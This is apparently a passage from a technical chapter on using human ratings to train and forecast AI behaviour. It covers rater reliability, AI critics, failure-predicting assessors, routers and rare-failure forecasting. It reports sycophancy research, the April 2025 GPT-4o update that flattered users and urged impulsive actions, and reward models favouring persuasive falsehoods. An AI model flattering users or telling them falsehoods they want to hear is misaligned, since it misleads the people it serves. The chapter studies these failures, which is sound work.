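Raters can explain a choice without having looked closely at the replies. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and then justify each choice. In 200 cases the page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked, and in 91 per cent of these the participant didn't object. One participant praised the substituted reply as specific and accurate although it called Lucifer a planet. The swap came after the original choices, which may still have been sound, so the experiment doesn't show that 91 per cent of labels are unreliable. It does suggest that developers should be cautious about treating a written reason as evidence that the rater noticed a fault.

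Wu also reversed some of the labels in a set of comparisons and trained reward models on them. Reversing 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the scores of good and bad replies shrank much faster, and for the smaller of two models it halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were reversed. A developer who watches only accuracy could easily miss that raters were making more mistakes.

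### Whether AI can help raters

One response is to give raters an AI assistant that points out problems. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to criticise code. To get code with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The same contractors then compared and rated critiques of the code they had altered, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on those ratings with RLHF.

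CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques were more thorough than contractors working alone, but not more thorough than CriticGPT. They included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did.

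McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24 per cent of cases. Without a critique, second raters lowered a flawless rating that much in only 6 per cent of cases. This comparison somewhat overstates the critiques' effect, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors that had already passed human review. The team didn't test whether better labels lead to a better policy, and warned that a critic's consistent biases could end up in the training data.

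The most direct recent evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper in which people and an AI fact-checker judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6 per cent. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, people were right on 71.3 per cent and the AI on 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

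The team then gave groups of raters different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Showing search results and relevant quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so on average the addition made no measurable difference. For the shop, this suggests showing raters the relevant clause of the returns policy next to the reply and leaving the verdict to them.

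The combined system reached 91.3 per cent when the human raters were given quotations. Some of the last two percentage points may have come from practice, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could return. In a final round with more experienced raters, the combined system scored 90.3 per cent when the raters had no assistance. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them perform worse. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep adapting the assistance as raters improve.

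Studies of related tasks also found that the form of help matters. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to name the law it broke while an AI gave them faulty advice. Their odds of choosing correctly were about eleven times higher with "evaluative" assistance, which generally sets out evidence for and against the options, than with a conventional recommendation with an explanation. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court filings were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an assistant that cited the documents.

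People may also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in an AI judge's output on teaching videos, and experts then checked it. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted mistakes and 10 per cent of the correct judgements. They could also revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's, and did so about as often when the AI was wrong (21 per cent) as when it was right (17 per cent). A developer who collected only the final ratings would have missed much of what the experts noticed.

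## Predicting failures before the system answers

A detector that checks finished replies can also help predict failures before the assistant replies. The chance of failure on a request is an average over the replies the assistant might give, so the shop can use the detector to estimate that average for old requests and train a second model to predict it for new ones.

### From judging replies to judging requests

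The shop first has its assistant answer an old request several times. The detector estimates the probability that each reply breaks the returns policy, and the shop averages the estimates. If *f* is the detector's estimate and o₁ to oₙ are the sampled replies to request *i*, the average is

q(i) = (f(i, o₁) + … + f(i, oₙ)) / n.

The shop repeats this for thousands of requests, then trains a second model, *g*, to minimise the average squared difference between g(i) and q(i). This model takes only the request as input, so it can forecast the chance of failure on a new request before the assistant has written anything.

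Here are five replies to the customer with the cracked kettle.

| Sampled reply | Detector's estimate of failure |
|---|---|
| Promises a refund | 0.90 |
| Offers a replacement | 0.05 |
| Offers a replacement and asks for a photo | 0.10 |
| Apologises at length and promises a refund | 0.85 |
| Offers a replacement or a repair | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.40** |

Five replies give only a rough estimate. The standard error here is 0.19, so another five replies could easily have averaged 0.2 or 0.6. Much of this noise cancels out in training, because the second model learns from many similar requests. With 100 requests like this one and five replies to each, the standard error of the overall average would be about 0.02.

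The detector's own mistakes don't cancel out when its scores are averaged. Suppose the people who labelled its training data liked long apologies and overlooked the false promises in them. The detector might then give the fourth reply 0.05 instead of 0.85, which would lower the average to 0.24. Sampling more replies would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Take a detector that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good replies. If the assistant's true failure rate on a request is *t*, the detector flags a share of

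0.9t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.05 + 0.85t.

This gives 39 per cent for a true failure rate of 40 per cent, which is close enough, but 5.1 per cent for a true rate of 0.1 per cent, which is about fifty times too high. The shop could correct the estimate by subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.85, but only if the detector's error rates are the same for every kind of request.

The second model adds errors of its own. It may not distinguish a kettle bought forty days ago from one bought twenty days ago, even though only the more recent purchase qualifies for a refund. A reward model trained on comparisons can't simply replace the detector, because its scores have no fixed zero.

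If staff have already judged one reply to each of many requests, the shop can skip the detector and train the second model directly on those judgements, as developers usually do with assessors. But the detector can label far more replies than the staff could read.

### Choosing a model from people's votes

Large public collections of human judgements consist mostly of comparisons, and developers have used them to build routers, which choose a language model for each request before any model answers it. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) wanted to send a request to an expensive model only when a cheap one would do noticeably worse. The expensive model was GPT-4, at about $24.70 per million tokens, and the cheap one was Mixtral 8x7B, at $0.24.

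RouteLLM trained its routers on about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The votes covered 64 models, so very few compared any given pair. The team therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by their Arena scores, and treated the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak". It discarded the replies and kept only the requests and the winners. A router learned to estimate the probability that the strong model would win, and sent the request to GPT-4 if that probability exceeded a chosen threshold.

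The table shows what percentage of requests had to go to GPT-4 to close half the gap in quality between the two models. It gives the result for the best of four routers on each test, which slightly overstates how well the method works. MT Bench has 160 open-ended questions, and an AI judge scores the answers. MMLU has multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems.

| Router | MT Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
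|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Trained on votes alone | 25 | 45 | 54 |
| Trained on votes and extra labels | 13 | 35 | 34 |

Routers trained on votes alone halved the number of calls to GPT-4 on the open-ended questions, but did about as well as chance on the questions with a right answer. For MMLU, the extra labels came from about 1,500 questions with known answers, less than 2 per cent of the training data. These questions were from MMLU itself, so their similarity to the test may have mattered as much as having labels for correctness. For the other two tests, the extra labels were about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700.

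The routers also worked without retraining on MT Bench with two new pairs of models, Claude 3 Opus with Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B with 8B. Ong and colleagues suggest that the routers had learned which kinds of request strong models answer better than weak ones.

Predicting which model will win is different from predicting failure. Suppose voters prefer a correct reply to an incorrect one, and choose at random when both are correct or both are wrong. If the strong model succeeds with probability *s* and the cheap one with probability *c*, the strong model wins with probability

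1/2 + (s − c)/2.

| Request | Cheap model succeeds | Strong model succeeds | Strong model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a password | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Replace a cracked kettle | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| Refund a split payment | 5% | 5% | 50% |

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two success rates, so a perfect router would send both the password request and the split payment request to the cheap model. This saves money, since the strong model would do no better on either. But a shop couldn't use the router's prediction to decide which of the two requests to hand to staff, because the prediction doesn't distinguish between them.

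Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a 2025 method from Frick and colleagues, covers many more models. They replaced the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models, and trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The scores depend on the request, so each request gets its own leaderboard. They tested the method on 41,507 new votes against an ordinary leaderboard, which gives each model the same score on every request. The ordinary leaderboard predicted votes somewhat better than a coin flip, and the new method's improvement over the ordinary leaderboard was several times as large as the ordinary leaderboard's improvement over a coin flip.

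The team then entered its routers in the Arena as if they were single models. The best one, choosing among 34 models, scored 1389, while the strongest of those models scored 1364. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 25 points means winning about 54 per cent of votes. On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, a larger router choosing from a smaller pool also scored higher than any single model in that pool. Votes evidently contain some information about correctness. RouteLLM's routers may not have learned it because they had far fewer votes, though the tests also differed.

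*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) notes that current leaderboards rank models from pairwise preferences, without absolute scores. One version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard can go further because it also learns from votes that both replies are bad. It predicts these votes with the same formula that Rho and Lee use for rejecting both replies. Two models that both score 2 on a request have a 6 per cent chance of this verdict, and two that both score −1 have a 58 per cent chance. This predicts failure if failure means that a voter would reject both replies. It can still miss a false promise that voters don't recognise. It may also predict too few rejections if voters become harder to please after the system is trained, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu found in Arena votes from 2023 and 2024.

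### Learning from right and wrong answers

Assessors trained on correctness avoid some of these problems, because each label records whether one system succeeded on one request. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built one for GPT-3 and a group of Google models. The models had to convert dates, names, phone numbers and similar data into a standard format, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly.

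Their assessor was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It used simple features of the request, such as whether the text contained digits or an @ sign, along with the number of worked examples in the prompt and the size of the language model. It was much smaller than the models whose success it predicted. The team then tried rejecting every request for which the assessor gave GPT-3 less than a 1 per cent chance of success.

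| | GPT-3 fails | GPT-3 succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Accepted | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |
| **Total** | 11,118 | 13,707 | 24,825 |

The rule saved a good deal of computing by avoiding 46 per cent of the failures, and it lost 1.6 per cent of the correct answers (the paper rounds this to about 1.5). It raised the success rate of accepted requests from 55 to 69 per cent, but nearly a third of them still failed.

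The table also shows that the assessor underestimated the success rate of the requests it rejected. It gave each of them less than a 1 per cent chance of success, but 4.2 per cent would have succeeded. Its AUC was 0.92 for GPT-3, but some of that was probably because it had access to the number of examples in the prompt. The largest GPT-3 model was right 56 per cent of the time with one example and almost 90 per cent with ten. The number of examples would not help predict failures for a shop whose requests all come in the same format.

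Features like @ signs are also useless for most other tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced features that can describe any question. Its test collection, ADeLe, has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A language model rated each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people, knowledge of various fields, and how unusual or long the task is. A further rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

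These ratings can help explain a failure as well as predict it. If a question requires level 4 in logical reasoning and a model usually handles only up to level 2, the model will probably fail. The team trained a random forest for each of 15 language models to predict success from the ratings. The table compares these forests with two other kinds of assessor, with results averaged over the 15 models. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed success rates, so lower is better.

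| Assessor | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest using the ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Random forest using numerical summaries of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.043 | 0.075 |

On familiar tasks, a language model trained on the text of the questions ranked them as well as the ratings did. Predictions based on the ratings were better calibrated and better on new tasks, which matters to any business whose customers keep asking new kinds of questions.

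An AUC of 0.81 still leaves many mistakes. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, a shop that sends staff 90 per cent of the requests its assistant would fail on will also send them about half of the requests it would have handled correctly. The scales also mostly measure how hard a question is. An assistant that understands the returns policy may still promise refunds because raters rewarded it for pleasing customers, and a difficulty rating won't predict that. The paper suggests that researchers could add scales for tendencies related to safety or fairness.

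*PredictaBoard* (2025) measures the practical value of a forecast by scoring a language model together with the assessor that predicts its failures. The score is the share of requests the pair can accept while keeping the error rate among them below a set tolerance. These accepted requests are called the "safe operating zone". Suppose a shop's assistant would fail on 200 of 1,000 requests. The shop could rank the requests by their forecast chance of success and accept them from the top down for as long as the error rate stays below its tolerance.

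| Requests accepted | Failures among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Top 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Top 600 | 36 | 6% |
| Top 800 | 96 | 12% |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If the shop tolerates errors on 3 per cent of accepted requests, it can let the assistant answer 40 per cent of all requests. If it tolerates 1 per cent, it can accept only 20 per cent, and a few more failures near the top of the ranking would leave almost no requests it could accept. AUC can hide this weakness because it weights every pair of cases equally, wherever they are in the ranking. An assessor that ranked requests at random would not help, because the error rate would be about 20 per cent however few requests the shop accepted.

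### Forecasts by people and by the models themselves

Customers make forecasts like these when they choose between asking a chatbot and asking a person. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which Dreyfuss and Raux asked ordinary people to predict when an AI system would succeed. Their average Brier score was about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. They would have done about as well by answering 50 per cent every time, which scores exactly 0.25.

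People judged the AI as they would another person, so one error on an easy question made them distrust it and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much. They then tended to give it every task or none. For example, a customer who sees the assistant correctly explain an obscure warranty clause might believe its false promise of a refund.

Zhou and colleagues report a 2024 study in which people's ratings of a question's difficulty predicted fairly well whether language models would answer it correctly. But people made poor use of difficulty when they had to spot wrong answers. A developer might do better by collecting the difficulty ratings and training an assessor to predict failure from them.

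A language model can also estimate its own chance of success, usually with the probability it gave to its answer. In the 2022 tests on data formatting, GPT-3's estimates had a Brier score of 0.110, better than the assessor's 0.135. Most of the difference was in calibration, which the team thought they could improve by adjusting the assessor's forecasts afterwards. GPT-3 had to answer each request before its estimate was available, so using the estimate couldn't save the computation needed to answer.

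RLHF can make such estimates less reliable. According to Zhou and colleagues, language models were becoming better calibrated until later training, including reinforcement learning from human preferences, significantly worsened their calibration. One possible reason follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 60 per cent of questions of a certain kind, and "yes" is correct for 60 per cent of them. If the reward model can't distinguish those questions from the rest, it gives "yes" a score of 0.6 and "no" a score of 0.4. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "yes" by exp((0.6 − 0.4)/0.1), or about 7.4, so the model then answers "yes" 92 per cent of the time.

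This change makes the model right more often, because always choosing the likelier answer is the best strategy. But the chance that "yes" is correct is still 60 per cent, so the model's figure of 92 per cent is no longer an estimate of it. A shop that used the model's probabilities to decide when to involve staff would trust the model far too much. The shop could correct the probabilities using a sample of checked answers, but would need to check again after each round of training.

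### Failures too rare to show up in a test

All these forecasts rely on having seen similar failures before. If the assistant makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 replies to a particular request, five sampled replies will almost certainly not include it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from small tests to much larger numbers of requests. The method starts from the probability that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour, which the shop estimated by averaging over five replies.

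They found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, −ln Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In the example below, the shop has measured the first two rows and extrapolated the others.

| One request in | Failure probability | −ln of the probability |
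|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | 5.18 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 3.89 |

The factor is 6.91/9.21 = 0.75. After testing 1,000 requests, the shop would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 to make the assistant fail about 2 per cent of the time. In practice, the team fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in its test set, so a few unusual requests could change the forecast a lot.

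They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but it means that the true value behind a forecast of 2 per cent could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20 per cent. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the requests, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

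Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. No single request looks dangerous, so a forecast that considers one request at a time could miss the problem.

Human raters could not easily have supplied the data for this method. In most of the experiments, the team calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword directly from the model, without sampling any replies. The team also tried sampling at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and searching them for keywords. The shop would have to sample replies and have a detector judge them, because a false promise of a refund can be worded in many ways. If the detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of good replies, these false alarms would hide any failure rate far below that.

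The forecasts also don't identify which future request will cause the failure. They could help the shop decide whether to launch an assistant, but not which customers to pass to staff. Jones and colleagues assumed that future requests would be of the same kind as the test requests, and didn't test what happens when people change their requests after learning what works.

### What ratings add to correctness labels

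Many requests have no correct answer to check against, and ratings may be the only evidence of how well a system handles them. A shop can check a reply about refunds against its returns policy, but it needs customers to judge whether an apology sounds sincere. Ratings from real users also show which requests people send. In RouteLLM, votes helped with open-ended questions but hardly at all with multiple-choice ones until the team added some labels for correctness, which suggests using ratings for open-ended requests and adding correctness labels where answers can be checked.

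The shop could therefore train two assessors, one on customers' satisfaction and another on staff verdicts about whether replies match the returns policy. Combining the labels into one score would be a mistake, because customers may give a high rating to a false promise that staff would mark as wrong. The satisfaction assessor would learn more from scores or thumbs-downs on single replies than from comparisons between replies.

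Rare failures remain a problem because most of them never receive a rating. If 100 of the assistant's 100,000 replies break the returns policy and one customer in a hundred rates a reply, the shop can expect a rating for about one of the violations, and that rating may well be a thumbs-up. Provoking violations deliberately would give the assessor more examples, but its probabilities would then need the same correction as a detector's.

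Forecasts also go out of date when the assistant changes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that Chatbot Arena's current ranking method assumes that models stay the same and gives old and new votes equal weight. If an update cut the shop's failure rate on faulty goods from 40 to 5 per cent, an assessor trained on the old record would keep sending those customers to staff. RouteLLM's success with new pairs of models doesn't remove this risk, because a request can still be harder for the weaker model after both models have improved.

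Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, propose testing a new model on a small set of reference requests and combining the results with earlier models' records to predict whether it will succeed on other requests. This is much easier with correctness labels, because a stored answer can be used to mark any model's reply, while a customer's rating applies only to the reply the customer read. To reuse old ratings for a new assistant, the shop has to train a detector or reward model on those ratings and apply it to the new replies. The trained model may miss mistakes that the old assistant never made.

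## Forecasting what training on ratings will teach a model

An assessor trained on one assistant's record is of limited use for predicting the behaviour of an assistant that hasn't been trained yet. If the ratings that will train the new assistant have already been collected, a developer can study them first. The developer usually labels the rated replies by features, such as whether a reply agrees with the user, is long, refuses or hedges. The developer then estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, and predicts that training will make the favoured features more common.

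### From ratings to a forecast

Suppose the shop has 1,000 comparisons in which one reply grants the customer's request and the other doesn't. In 900 of them the granting reply is longer, and raters chose it 80 per cent of the time. In the other 100 it is shorter, and raters chose it 60 per cent of the time. Granting replies won 78 per cent of all the comparisons, but evidently this was partly because they were usually longer.

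Logistic regression separates the two effects. For each comparison between replies A and B, let φ₁ be +1 if only A grants the request, −1 if only B does and 0 if they are alike. Let φ₂ record in the same way which reply is longer. The model is

P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂),

where α₁ and α₂ measure how much raters favour each feature. The two percentages give two equations:

α₁ + α₂ = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386

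α₁ − α₂ = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

Hence α₁ = 0.896 and α₂ = 0.490. If two replies are equally long and only one grants the request, the model predicts that raters would choose that one σ(0.896) = 71 per cent of the time. If both grant the request, it predicts that raters would choose the longer one 62 per cent of the time.

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each reply's score calculated from its features. A reward model that learned the same pattern would score replies that grant the request 0.896 higher, other things being equal. In the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, this difference multiplies the odds of a granting reply by exp(0.896/β). The direction of the change can therefore be forecast from the ratings, but its size also depends on training settings such as β. If the present assistant grants 20 per cent of these requests, the forecast share is 38 per cent when β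 is 1, 60 per cent when β is 0.5 and over 99.9 per cent when β is 0.1.

The regression also assumes that the effects add together. Raters might like long replies to complaints but dislike them when a customer only wants to track a parcel. In Anthropic's comparisons, Oprea and Bâra found that features such as length and toxicity had weak effects on their own but influenced predictions in combination.

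### Whether raters reward agreement

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong or unhelpful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. All five assistants had learned partly from human feedback, so the team examined whether the ratings had encouraged sycophancy.

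"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies, from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, on 23 features. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3 per cent of the raters' choices on held-out pairs, nearly matching the roughly 72 per cent reached by a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

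Other things being equal, raters favoured replies that were truthful and replies that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Matching the user was consistently among the features that best predicted raters' choices, though not always the single best. Anthropic's raters were judging their own conversations, which may partly explain why they favoured replies that matched their views. Testing that explanation would require showing the same replies to raters who hadn't taken part in the conversations.

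No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Hard optimisation could still turn such a small preference into a large change in the model's replies. A 56 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, and with β at 0.1 the best policy would multiply the odds of a reply having that feature by eleven.

Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, offers a partial check because its reward model was trained partly on these comparisons. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy throughout its reinforcement learning and found that two kinds increased. Claude's feedback on an argument depended more on whether the user claimed to like it, and Claude more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another Anthropic model, that model repeated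 such mistakes less often and changed its answers less to suit the user.

The forecast was therefore right for some kinds of sycophancy and some ways of using the reward model. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. A developer who had only the regression could have predicted a risk of sycophancy, but not which kinds would increase.

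In a more direct test, the team collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies that either corrected the user or argued persuasively that the user was right. The reward model scored the persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so more ratings of the same kind might have repeated the error.

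### What the reward model takes from the ratings

The policy learns from the reward model's scores, not directly from the raters, so a forecaster should also examine those scores. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a small open reward model before and after training on Anthropic's comparisons. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the replies in 160,800 pairs for 19 features, then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the score.

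Before this training, a harmless reply scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Comparing the two versions shows what the model learned from the new ratings, as distinct from what it had already learned elsewhere.

The later model still disagreed with the human choice on 26 per cent of pairs. The paper's abstract ties this figure to the parts of the dataset where language models also disagreed with the raters, but the results show that it covers all pairs:

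| Reward model before and after training | Share of all pairs (%) | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 48 | 86 |
| Wrong, then right | 26 | 74 |
| Wrong both times | 18 | 34 |
| Right, then wrong | 8 | 47 |

The last column excludes the 73 per cent of pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

Revel and colleagues' term for these disagreements, "alignment resistance", makes them sound more mysterious than they need be. An accuracy of 74 per cent is ordinary for reward models on noisy comparisons, and many of the human choices were probably close calls or mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo tended to agree with the reward model on the disputed pairs, which supports this explanation, though two language models could also share a bias. For forecasting, the result means a developer can't assume the reward model will pass on every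 preference in its training data.

Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1 per cent of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Agreement with raters fell from 74 to 71 per cent, and only changes in how positive the replies sounded clearly mattered. A policy might exploit that sensitivity by becoming more cheerful, but the team didn't train one to find out.

### Finding features that nobody listed

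Both of these studies started from a list of features, so they could miss a preference that nobody had thought to include. *Inverse Constitutional AI* instead describes an automatic search for a short list of written principles that would let a language model reproduce the raters' choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences.

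The method turns both replies in a pair into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four per pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the replies. Another model checks the description on other pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects the raters' choice, holding length constant.

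The raters' choices aren't needed until that last step, so a developer can check beforehand whether the replies differ in ways that would reveal the preferences it wants to learn about. If both drafts in every pair promise a refund, the shop can't learn whether its raters like such promises or make a forecast about refunds, however many ratings it collects.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table lists some of the features they found and, for each, the estimated change in a reply's chance of winning.

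| Source of the ratings | Feature of the reply | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
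| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

On average, the features predicted choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model given the full text, so they miss much of what raters like. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings probably don't capture correctness. For the shop, the method might reveal that raters like refund promises, but it would be much less likely to reveal that they like promises that contradict the returns policy.

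Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices. Of these explanations, 60 per cent matched at least one feature active in the pair of replies being compared, against 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. This is encouraging, but Wu's experiment with swapped replies showed that people can sincerely justify choices they never made.

The results suggest that training on Arena votes would make a model refuse less and that training on Anthropic's comparisons would make it sound more certain. Movva and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Arena data made models less safe and Anthropic's data made them more overconfident. The match supports the method, but these effects were already known rather than forecast in advance.

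They also tested a reward model trained on the Arena votes. It chose the right reply in only 8.9 per cent of the safety cases on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25 per cent. The team then reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. A new reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2 per cent, with no measurable loss on other tasks. This is good evidence that those votes had caused the low safety score. However, the team did not train a policy on the new reward model's scores, and such a policy could still have changed in other ways.

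### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Two days later, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

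In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

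Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's own test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

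OpenAI afterwards said it would treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and run early trials of some updates with volunteers.

OpenAI judged user trials like this one partly by thumbs ratings and by which of two replies users preferred, which is much the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in the trial, and better statistics couldn't have fixed that.

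OpenAI could probably have spotted the problem by analysing the ratings before training. It could have labelled whether each rated reply agreed with or praised the user, then compared the thumbs-up rates of replies that did and didn't, for similar requests. Sharma and colleagues had found eighteen months earlier that paid raters' choices favoured agreement, and OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. But OpenAI couldn't have predicted from the ratings alone how far the model would change, because that depended on the other rewards.

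Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 below a frank one, and the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs have a weight of *w* and the main reward has the rest, the flattering reply's advantage is

0.5w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.3.

Training discourages flattery when *w* is 0.2, where the advantage is −0.14, and encourages it when *w* is 0.5, where the advantage is +0.10, even though the users' taste is the same in both cases. Outsiders would therefore have needed the real weights to make this forecast, even if they had every thumbs rating, and OpenAI hasn't published those weights.

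The analysis would also have helped OpenAI decide what to test. Sharma and colleagues published tests for sycophancy in 2023. In one, a model comments on the same argument several times, with the user claiming in turn to like it, dislike it or have written it. Running this test on the new GPT-4o before release would have taken little work compared with withdrawing the model.

### Ratings that fit more than one goal

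A developer who knows every reward may still be unable to tell what a model will learn, because different goals can explain the same ratings. The shop could separate the effect of granting from the effect of length only because the granting reply was shorter in 100 of its 1,000 comparisons. Without those 100, the shop would know only that α₁ + α₂ = 1.386, and three quite different explanations would fit equally well.

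| What raters reward | α₁ (granting) | α₂ (length) | Granting reply wins when longer | Granting reply wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
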